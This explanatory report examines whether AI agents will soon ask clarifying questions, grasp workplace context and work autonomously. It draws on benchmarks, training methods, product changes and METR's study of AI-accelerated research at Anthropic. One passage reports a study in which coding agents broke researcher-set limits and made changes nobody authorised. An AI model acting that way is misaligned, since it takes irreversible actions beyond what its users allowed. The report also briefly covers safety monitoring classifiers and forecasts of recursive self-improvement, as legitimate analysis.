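# Will AI systems soon ask questions back, understand context more deeply and act with greater autonomy?

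## What the three abilities are and how present systems are built

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Their makers also sell agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a code runner, to act over many steps. Chatbots and agents already ask some questions back, make some use of context and complete some work alone. People disagree about how far and how quickly they will improve.

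Suppose a sales manager types an instruction to an agent, "Clean up the customer database before Friday." A colleague of ten years might simply do it, but a newcomer would run into several problems. A fact is missing, because the company keeps a live copy and a test copy of the database and the manager has not said which one she means. "Clean up" is ambiguous, since it could mean merging duplicate entries, correcting addresses or deleting customers who stopped buying years ago. The office also has a rule, unstated because everyone knows it, against deleting a customer with an unpaid invoice. Even when everything else is clear, the manager may want to approve permanent deletions herself. The deadline also limits how long the agent can wait for an answer.

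*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), a method for testing agents on incomplete instructions, separates ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has several readings, each of which could plausibly satisfy the user. An underspecified request lacks information, and the task will fail or very probably fail without it. The paper sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. For the sales manager's request, the goal would be what a clean database looks like, the constraint would be the rule about unpaid invoices, the input would be the right copy, and the context might be a mailing that goes out on Friday.

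To find out which gaps matter, Pu and colleagues remove a piece of information from a complete task and run agents on what remains. They call the gap "outcome-critical" if the agents consistently fail, "divergent" if results vary from run to run, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed anyway, in which case asking about it wastes the user's time.

### Asking, using context and acting alone

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user, before or during a task, to get information it needs to do what the user wants. It is easy to make a model ask questions, for example by instructing it to ask three before every task. Asking at the right moment is much harder, because the system has to estimate how much it would gain from knowing the answer before acting. This expected gain is usually called the value of information, and the system has to weigh it against the burden of asking.

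Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants duplicates merged and a 20% chance that she wants old customers deleted. A wrong guess would take three hours to repair, and a question would take five minutes of her time. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes, which is more than five, so the agent should ask. If the doubt is about a date format, with even odds and a two-minute repair, the expected loss is only one minute, so the agent should pick a format. Timing also matters, because an answer that arrives after the deletion is worth very little.

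Models can ask too many questions or too few. Pu and colleagues found that some asked many unnecessary questions, while those that did not were much more likely to go ahead on wrong assumptions. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked often and gained a good deal in total but little per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked more selectively and gained more from each question. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is dated, but the trade-off remains, and later benchmarks such as HiL-Bench measure it.

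Clarifying questions also differ from requests for permission. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes cases where the agent needs approval to use a tool, for instance to delete files, from cases where it needs direction on a task with several valid approaches. An agent that asks permission to delete something has already decided what to delete, so it can ask at every step and still be cleaning the wrong database. Users also seem to treat the two kinds of checkpoint differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of proposed plans.

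The second ability, contextual understanding, means working out what the user wants from what she said, what she left unsaid and the surroundings. It partly replaces asking. An agent that reads the company's data policy, or notices that every earlier clean-up script skipped accounts with unpaid invoices, does not need to ask the manager about them. It may still not have grasped the reason for the rule, which is that the company would otherwise lose its record of a debt. Only a case that no document covers can test this, such as a customer who owes nothing but is suing the company. Researchers disagree about whether correct behaviour in enough new cases would count as understanding.

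"Autonomy" can mean capability, which is how much work a system can finish alone, or latitude, which is how much its makers and users allow it to do without approval. Public discussion often groups the two together. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reserve the word for something close to latitude. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can choose this level independently of what the agent is able to do.

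To show this, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same and consider one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the user in five different roles. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and the two divide the work. As a consultant, the user leaves the planning and execution to the agent, which asks for preferences, expert knowledge or a password. The user has less to do as an approver, and less still as an observer. Feng and colleagues also point out that a very limited program can be highly autonomous in their sense. For example, an agent that can only operate a calculator may run all day with no one watching.

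The distinction affects how to read test results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which leave out how much involvement an agent requests from its user. The sales manager can infer from a rising score that an agent could probably do more of the job, but she learns little about whether it will stop before the deletion.

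*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action and the tools available, regardless of who authorised the action. Deleting ten thousand customer records is a nuisance rather than a disaster if a backup exists, whether or not a manager approved the deletion.

These failures also occur separately in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a study described in Playtech's Romanian news report *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, gave three coding agents 2,208 underspecified requests of the kind that server administrators handle. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs broke at least one limit that the researchers had set. The study distinguishes acting on the wrong target, such as correctly executing a deletion on the wrong server, from changing the right target and then making further changes that nobody authorised. Better information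 would prevent the first kind of error, but an agent with perfect information could still commit the second, which depends on how much freedom the agent has to act.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the text. They split a vast collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from those before it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum of −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens). A token adds a lot to this sum if the model gave it a probability near 0, and almost nothing if the probability was near 1. The model learns grammar, facts, database commands and many office customs, to the extent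 that people have written them down, but not the customs of one particular sales department.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it helpful. In preference training, human or model raters compare pairs of answers to the same request. In a common version, developers fit a second model that gives each answer a score s, so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). They then train the main model to produce answers with high scores. The main model thus learns the raters' preferences, including whether they prefer an immediate answer or a question in return.

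Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the raters with a program. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This suits mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and coding, where it can run tests. For the customer database, a program could check that no duplicates remain, but not whether the manager wanted her old customers kept, unless someone had included that in the task beforehand.

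Once developers release a model, its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. Anything it needs to know about this company and this Friday must reach it through the context window, which OpenAI's glossary for its coding agent Codex defines as the maximum amount of information the model can consider at once. When a long job fills the window, the software summarises older material to make room, which OpenAI calls compaction. The summary can omit the one sentence about unpaid invoices. Codex can also keep "memories", stored context that it can reuse in later sessions. These are like notes given each morning to a temporary worker, who reads them but has gained no experience. They do not provide continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after release.

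Web search also only partly fills the gap. In autumn 2026, for the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a reporter asked three chatbots about recent events. ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 models as Apple's newest, while Claude, with search switched on, answered with the iPhone 17. One informal test is weak evidence about which product is better, but it shows that a model can rely on old knowledge even when search could provide newer information.

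### From a model to an agent

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which developers call a harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. When the model writes a tool call in the required form, for instance a command to list the tables in a database, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply or something stops it. The database job could take dozens of rounds of reading, counting, merging and checking.

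In a harness of this kind, the model can question the user by calling a tool. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, by Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, describes how his team arrived at this design. They first had the model attach questions to its finished plan, which confused it because the answers might contradict the plan. They then told it to write questions in a special text format, but it added stray sentences or dropped options. Their third attempt was a separate tool that shows the user a set of choices and halts the loop until the user answers. Shihipar also writes that early versions of the harness selected relevant pieces of code and gave them to the model, while later versions gave it a search tool. Within a year, the model went from barely being able to gather its own context to searching through several layers of files. Shihipar is describing his own product and gives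 no measurements, but the design change itself is documented.

Whether an agent asks therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. In *Grok 4.5 cannot use AskQuestion tool*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a user found that the question tool worked with one model but was unavailable with another, which had to ask its questions in plain text. A change in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code, restricts the equivalent tool to planning mode and tells the model in default mode that the tool is unavailable. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, but according to Anthropic they cannot use the question tool. A subagent doing the deleting would have no direct way to ask the manager which copy she meant.

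### What the products did by autumn 2026

Coding agents have gone furthest. Google's *Interactive Plan* (2025) announced in August that its agent Jules would read the user's code, ask clarifying questions and refine a plan before starting work. GitHub (2026) added a planning mode with a question tool to its Copilot command-line program in January, and *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced a similar mode for Google's program in March. Gemini's agent can read but not modify the user's files while it plans, so it could not change the customer records before the manager had seen a proposal.

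Products differ in what the agent does while it waits for an answer. Claude Code pauses. According to Cursor's changelog *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, its agent can now ask questions in any conversation, not only during planning, and can keep reading, editing or running commands until the answer comes. This saves time if the remaining work does not depend on the answer, but it could make matters worse if the agent has the wrong database open.

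Chatbots have also started to ask questions back, though less consistently. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that Claude had begun asking users clarifying questions about their prompts (Semafor, *Jack Clark*, 2026). In a test for the magazine XDA, the journalist Mahnoor Faisal gave three chatbots the same five deliberately vague tasks (retold in Czech in Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT, Claude a Gemini dostaly stejné neurčité úkoly. Jeden chatbot výrazně zaostal*). When asked for a company website, ChatGPT built one at once on its own assumptions, while Claude first asked about the business and the features it needed. But when asked to choose between two kinds of tablet, ChatGPT offered a questionnaire. Five tasks and one judge can't establish a general difference between the products, but the same chatbot evidently asks in some cases and guesses in others.

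A system can also give an answer that the user can adjust, instead of asking a question first. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* describes an October 2026 update that lets ChatGPT produce, for example, a plan for a roast dinner with an adjustable number of guests. This may well be better than a question when planning a dinner, but it does not work when deleting something.

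AI systems have also gained more autonomy over the same months. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. In this mode, the user no longer approves each action. Instead, a second program checks each one and blocks those it classes as risky. In October the company opened a trial of Claude Duet, which its *Release notes* describe as a proactive agent. The German site ifun.de reports in *Claude Duet* that the assistant works in the background and should seek consent before it sends messages or makes payments. According to the same report, Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge how urgent a message is.

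### What "soon" means and what would count as arrival

This report uses two time windows so that predictions about "soon" can be tested. The near one runs to the end of 2027, a little over a year after the products just described, and the longer one runs to the end of 2029.

It is more useful to say an ability has arrived when it works reliably in ordinary use than when it succeeds once in a demonstration, which all three did some time ago. Ordinary use means default settings, people who have never learned to write careful instructions, and requests that nobody prepared as a test. To meet this standard for asking, an agent would have to ask the questions whose answers change the result and skip most of the others, without the user first switching on a planning mode. For context, it would have to find and respect norms like the one about unpaid invoices across many workplaces, including in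 cases the written rules do not cover.

A more autonomous system would have to finish long jobs reliably enough that the user no longer needs to check every step, while still stopping for decisions the user has reserved. Researchers often describe capability by a task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That success rate is often 50%, which few sales managers would accept from an agent working unsupervised in a live customer database.

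## The case that all three are arriving with present methods

Many people who build AI systems or follow them closely think that developers can reach this standard without inventing anything new. They expect the training methods described above, applied to more kinds of task, to make all three abilities reliable within a few years. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. If developers can score a behaviour, they can train a model to do more of it.
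2. Developers can score useful questions, correct use of context and long unaided work.
3. Scores on the abilities that researchers measure have risen steadily for years, and lately faster.
4. AI systems now speed up the development of better AI systems.
5. So the remaining gaps should close within a few years.

The claim about scoring comes from experience with code and mathematics, where reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has driven much of the progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. People who hold this view see no reason why asking should be different. A developer could take a complete version of the database task, delete the sentence that identifies the live copy, and have a second model play the sales manager and answer questions. The score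 could be

score = (1 if the final database is right, otherwise 0) − 0.05 × (number of questions).

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of guessing the right copy. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.8. If it asks the one question that settles it, it scores 0.95, and if it asks that question and four useless ones, it scores 0.75. Training on thousands of such tasks should therefore favour the single useful question, and researchers have already tried versions of this. A developer could score how well the agent uses context in a similar way, by leaving traces of the rule about unpaid invoices in old scripts and checking whether the agent deleted the records of anyone who owes money.

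The claim about trends rests largely on the task horizons that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has measured since 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an update to that series, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The essay leaves three possibilities: models max out the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace slows, or general AI arrives in the late 2020s. This puts some pressure on sceptics to explain which of the first two they expect and why. The research institute Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024.

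### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training, staffing data, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for such work, though AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them.

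METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare models released years apart. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

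The estimate is a ratio of two growth rates, so it depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. If Anthropic was improving unusually slowly before October 2025, ordinary progress since then would look like an acceleration, and METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and at 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

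OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher. The two series are not strictly comparable, but progress may well have doubled at Anthropic without doubling across the industry.

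METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, tentatively about 80%, according to Lorica. If that figure is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI would still be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves the contribution of AI uncertain.

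Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if they are right, this does not make progress 12 times as fast, because a researcher who spends half her day writing code can at most double her output, no matter how fast AI writes the code.

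The same problem affects counts of code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's products in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that eight times as much code would mean research sped up by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.7, if AI sped up unimportant code more than important code. The factor would be lower if the new code is wordier or if much of it is barely worth having.

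Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a company does not get more of that because its staff work faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that making researchers' labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. A power law through this one point would be

speed-up of progress ≈ (speed-up of labour)^0.4.

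By this rough formula, Anthropic's staff would have to work five to six times as fast to double the pace of progress. The 12-fold speedup from the polls would make progress about 2.7 times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate are therefore closer than they look, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but its researchers are not confident about this because their view changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail. Anthropic's staff told them that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this will soon change.

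Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

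METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The dated forecasts

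In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would. The forecast explicitly includes clarifying questions, and knowing when to ask them requires understanding a good deal of context. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that the forecast would come true by early 2027 at about 6%. The deadline is now close, and the forecast looks unlikely to come true because METR found that AI still mainly assists Anthropic's own researchers.

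Anthropic's later forecast, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), is narrower and concerns capability. Anthropic suggested that if the trend in task horizons continues, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes this as a system that can advance research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The company also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set both goals and measures its own progress. Because the intern's tasks are well-defined, someone has to remove the ambiguity before it starts, so a company could reach this goal with an agent that never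 asks a useful question.

Some people outside the companies extrapolate further. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd concluded that Claude would lead most of that research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (the "RSI" of his title), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

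Such extrapolations have overshot before. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its fast version, according to Naam, AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group's leaders have since revised their forecasts. Naam also cites Todd's estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours.

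Redwood Research's 2026 essay on Claude Mythos gives later forecasts. Its author's median was four years for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over all of a leading developer's programming, and five years for AI that matches human researchers at AI development. These dates, around 2030 and 2031, are just outside the longer window used here. But he also wrote that if Mythos really had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, his medians would drop to about 1.3 and 2.5 years, or roughly 2027 and 2028. He estimated that this productivity gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, slightly less than METR has since estimated. Anyone who accepts both METR's estimate and its explanation therefore has a reason to prefer the earlier dates.

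| Forecast | What should exist, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's submission to the White House | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Capability and asking directly; context by implication |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | Tasks that take a person weeks, in 2027, if the trend holds | Capability |
| Todd's extrapolation | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research, plausibly by the end of 2027 | Capability in AI research |
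| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision by March 2028 | Capability in AI research |
| Redwood Research | An automated coder around 2030; parity with human AI researchers around 2031 | Capability in programming and AI research |

Apart from Anthropic's submission, these are forecasts of capability, mostly in software and AI research. They don't cover how much latitude agents will have, and they are only weak evidence that an agent will ask the sales manager which customers she wants to keep.

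### From scored tasks to ordinary requests

The argument is weakest in assuming that behaviour developers train on scored tasks will carry over to requests that nobody has prepared for scoring. In the training exercise above, the simulated manager answers at once and knows what she wants, and her request lacks only the sentence that the developer deleted. A real manager may be in a meeting and unable to answer, or may not decide what "clean" means until she sees a list of the customers she would lose. An agent could learn to spot deleted sentences very well without learning to notice that a manager has not made up her mind.

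Proponents expect variety to solve this, because if the training tasks differ enough, a general habit of noticing gaps should earn more reward than a collection of tricks. OpenAI has some evidence from real work that progress carries over. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post under the same main title, reported in November how often coding agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers needed this work done and had not written it as a test, so these figures are better evidence of progress in ordinary use than a benchmark score.

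OpenAI warns that better models may not account for the whole rise, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they assigned as the models improved. The company's heavy spending on agents is another reason for caution. Its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, at the prices customers pay, and the sales manager's employer is unlikely to spend that much on a clean-up.

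Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 25% when writing code for running finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of the gap. But a program can readily test whether code for running models works and gives the right output, so developers evidently cannot count on quick success at a type of work just because they can score it.

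OpenAI's agents succeeded only 29% of the time when they built environments for training and evaluating models. This matters here because developers need such environments to turn a behaviour like asking good questions into a score. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and found a similar weakness. In one of the tasks that call for judgement, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. AI may be speeding up research a good deal while helping much less with the work that would extend training to asking questions and understanding context. People still have to decide what a good question is and how to score it.

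Developers can reply that a language model can score work without a fixed answer to check against. A person can describe what a good question looks like, and the model can then grade thousands of attempts against that description. Chan and Huamani explain that language models already grade some of the "well-specified" tasks in METR's study of Anthropic. This extends scoring to much more office work, but agents also learn from the grader's mistakes. If the grader cannot tell a question worth the manager's time from one that merely sounds careful, it will train agents to sound careful. In another of METR's judgement tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

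It is also unclear whether the recent acceleration extends to this kind of work. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its headline figures suggest. METR also has doubts about how far its doubling trend applies to broader, less well-defined tasks. The trends therefore support a forecast of rapid gains on well-specified work by the end of 2027. They are much weaker evidence for gains in asking questions and understanding context, because the fast-rising scores mostly come from tasks in which someone has already supplied the missing information.

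OpenAI's own researchers see a similar division of labour. They still consider themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. They also credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. But one pretraining researcher, who believes he is better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, was not at all sure that this would remain true for long.

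## The case that judgement and knowledge of the situation will come later

Many people accept that agents will keep improving at work that a program can check, but expect them to lag in judgement and in knowing how a particular workplace operates. On this middle view, an agent may well be able to merge duplicate records in a customer database without errors by the end of 2027, but still not know which customers the company must be most careful not to offend.

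Three arguments support this view. Training gives models a weak signal on tasks where success is slow to show or hard to define. Much of the knowledge models need exists only in people's heads. And models do not learn on the job as an employee does. A developer could solve any one of these problems and still face the other two.

### Work that developers cannot replay

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke in April 2026 at the conference described in Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*. According to a summary of his talk that MarketNews reposted, he argued that traditional software automates what people can specify, while language models and reinforcement learning automate what people can verify. Models improve quickly at mathematics and coding because the tasks are "resettable, repeatable, and rewardable", which leaves their abilities uneven. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*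 retells an example from the talk of models that excel at code but give foolish advice about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that for agents to improve quickly at a task, it must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A task is grindable if a thousand copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point in a simulator that always behaves the same way. Developers can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Patel thinks this helps explain why agents have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding. He expects rapid progress on websites once agents can build faithful copies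 of common applications to practise on.

But nobody can copy a company, a lawsuit or an election campaign in this way. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rewind events to find out which decision mattered. Suppose that asking one extra question raises the share of database clean-ups that the manager is still happy with a year later from 80% to 90%. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the number of trials needed to detect the difference reliably is about

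16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.1² ≈ 200

for each way of working, where p is the average success rate and d the difference. A simulator could run 400 clean-ups in an afternoon, but a company that cleans its database four times a year would need a century. An employee learns from far fewer cases, because she can think about why one clean-up went wrong. Patel puts the efficiency with which models learn from examples during training at about a millionth of a person's.

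Patel considers it an open question whether judgement will carry over from simulated tasks to real ones, as the optimists expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel takes this as a hint that judgement may not carry over. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since trouble with longer inputs is weak evidence about whether good judgement transfers. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks are more direct evidence, though there were only a few such tasks.

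### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argues that people know things about their work that models have no access to. According to Bonnie Chase, who writes for the search-software company Vespa, he expects people to keep "a fundamental context advantage" for a long time. She says it includes relationships, business priorities and a sense of which plausible ideas would never work in practice.

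Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, conclude that however capable models become, some context will always stay in people's heads or in an organisation's "tribal knowledge", where no model can infer it from its surroundings. They expect every application to need a human in the loop.

Their benchmark cannot establish this. For each task, annotators removed or obscured several pieces of essential information, stored the answers in a hidden registry, and rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. This is a good way to test whether agents ask, but it assumes that the knowledge cannot be obtained any other way. It does not measure how often that is true in real offices, where old emails, scripts and recorded meetings contain many traces of unwritten rules.

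The strength of the argument depends on why the agent lacks the knowledge. If the company's data policy sits on a server that the agent can't open, someone can give it access. The rule about unpaid invoices is harder to find, but anyone in the office could state it in a sentence. The manager's sense of which customers would take offence is harder still, because she may recognise such a customer by name but be unable to give a rule. And if she hasn't yet decided what "clean" means, the agent has nothing to find. Better search helps with the data policy and perhaps with the invoices, but hardly at all with the last two.

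Written records also leave out how people arrived at their results. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, points out that even where raw data exists, it omits the experts' trial and error and their interpretation of evidence. For example, the old clean-up scripts show that someone skipped the accounts with unpaid invoices, but not the earlier argument with the finance department.

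### Learning on the job

A new employee picks up much of this within months, without anyone writing it down. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents could not replace employees, partly because you can't just tell them something and have them remember it. He thought fixing this and their other shortcomings would take about a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed that such replacements were not coming in 2025, but added that coding agents that run tools in a loop were already here.

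Karpathy himself soon came to rely on coding agents. By March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. Such a large change within five months is a reason to distrust ten-year forecasts, including his. But it happened in coding, where his own account predicts the fastest gains and where an agent can reread the project each morning, so it is weak evidence that agents will soon learn an office's customs.

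Researchers at the leading companies have disagreed about how hard continual learning is to solve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect it to be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By that autumn, products such as Codex still relied on stored notes, so Douglas was right only if notes and longer contexts count as a satisfying solution.

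In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also observed that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be wasted effort if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system could learn Excel at work. Notes on the essay in *What are we scaling?* (2025) give his estimate as another 5 to 10 years until models learn on the job as well as people.

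The companies might be hedging, or they might need the trained skills as a starting point. Patel takes the second possibility seriously in his later essay. He now thinks training on checkable tasks has produced agents competent enough to be sent out to gain real experience, and he sketches how they might learn from it by the end of 2027. This is consistent with his earlier estimate, since a first working version could arrive years before one that matches an employee.

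### Substitutes for continual learning

Some optimists think models may never need to learn in this sense. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps developers could fit six months of experience into the context window. A long context keeps the exact wording of everything in it, and models learn quickly from what it contains. An agent that reads one email giving a rule for unpaid invoices can apply that rule at once.

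The drawback is that the model has to keep a set of intermediate results in memory for each token in its context. Patel calculates that in Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, these take up 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens need about 320 gigabytes. He estimates that one hour of video uses about a million tokens. Pretraining compresses its data to about 0.075 bits per token, or one 35-millionth of the 320 kilobytes. Newer designs reduce the memory needed by summarising the intermediate results or consulting only part of them, but lose some exactness. The contents of the context window are also lost when the session ends unless the software saves them.

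Written notes, such as Codex's memories, are much cheaper. If the agent keeps them in a file, the manager can open it and correct anything the agent misunderstood. Notes keep facts and instructions that the agent recognised as important, but omit anything it failed to notice and skills that cannot be put into words. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes to another student who has never held the instrument.

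With retrieval, the software stores past sessions and searches them for passages relevant to the current task. This keeps the original words, including details nobody thought to note, but the search can miss relevant passages. A search for "duplicate customers" may not find the manager's remark in March that one of them was about to sue. The agent must also work out again what the old passages imply.

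Developers can also update the model's weights. In principle, the model then keeps general lessons and skills without using any context, which is closest to how an employee learns. But ordinary training needs many examples. According to Patel, Cursor updates the model that suggests edits in its code editor using over 400 million requests a day, all of which train it to predict one thing, whether the user will accept an edit. One manager's weekly corrections provide very little data by comparison. Training on them can also overwrite things the model already knew.

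Separate weights are also expensive to run, because an AI company normally serves many users with one copy of a model. In an episode summarised in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel suggests that giving an individual user their own model could be more than a hundred times less efficient, but that this would be much less of a problem for a large company with many employees and agents.

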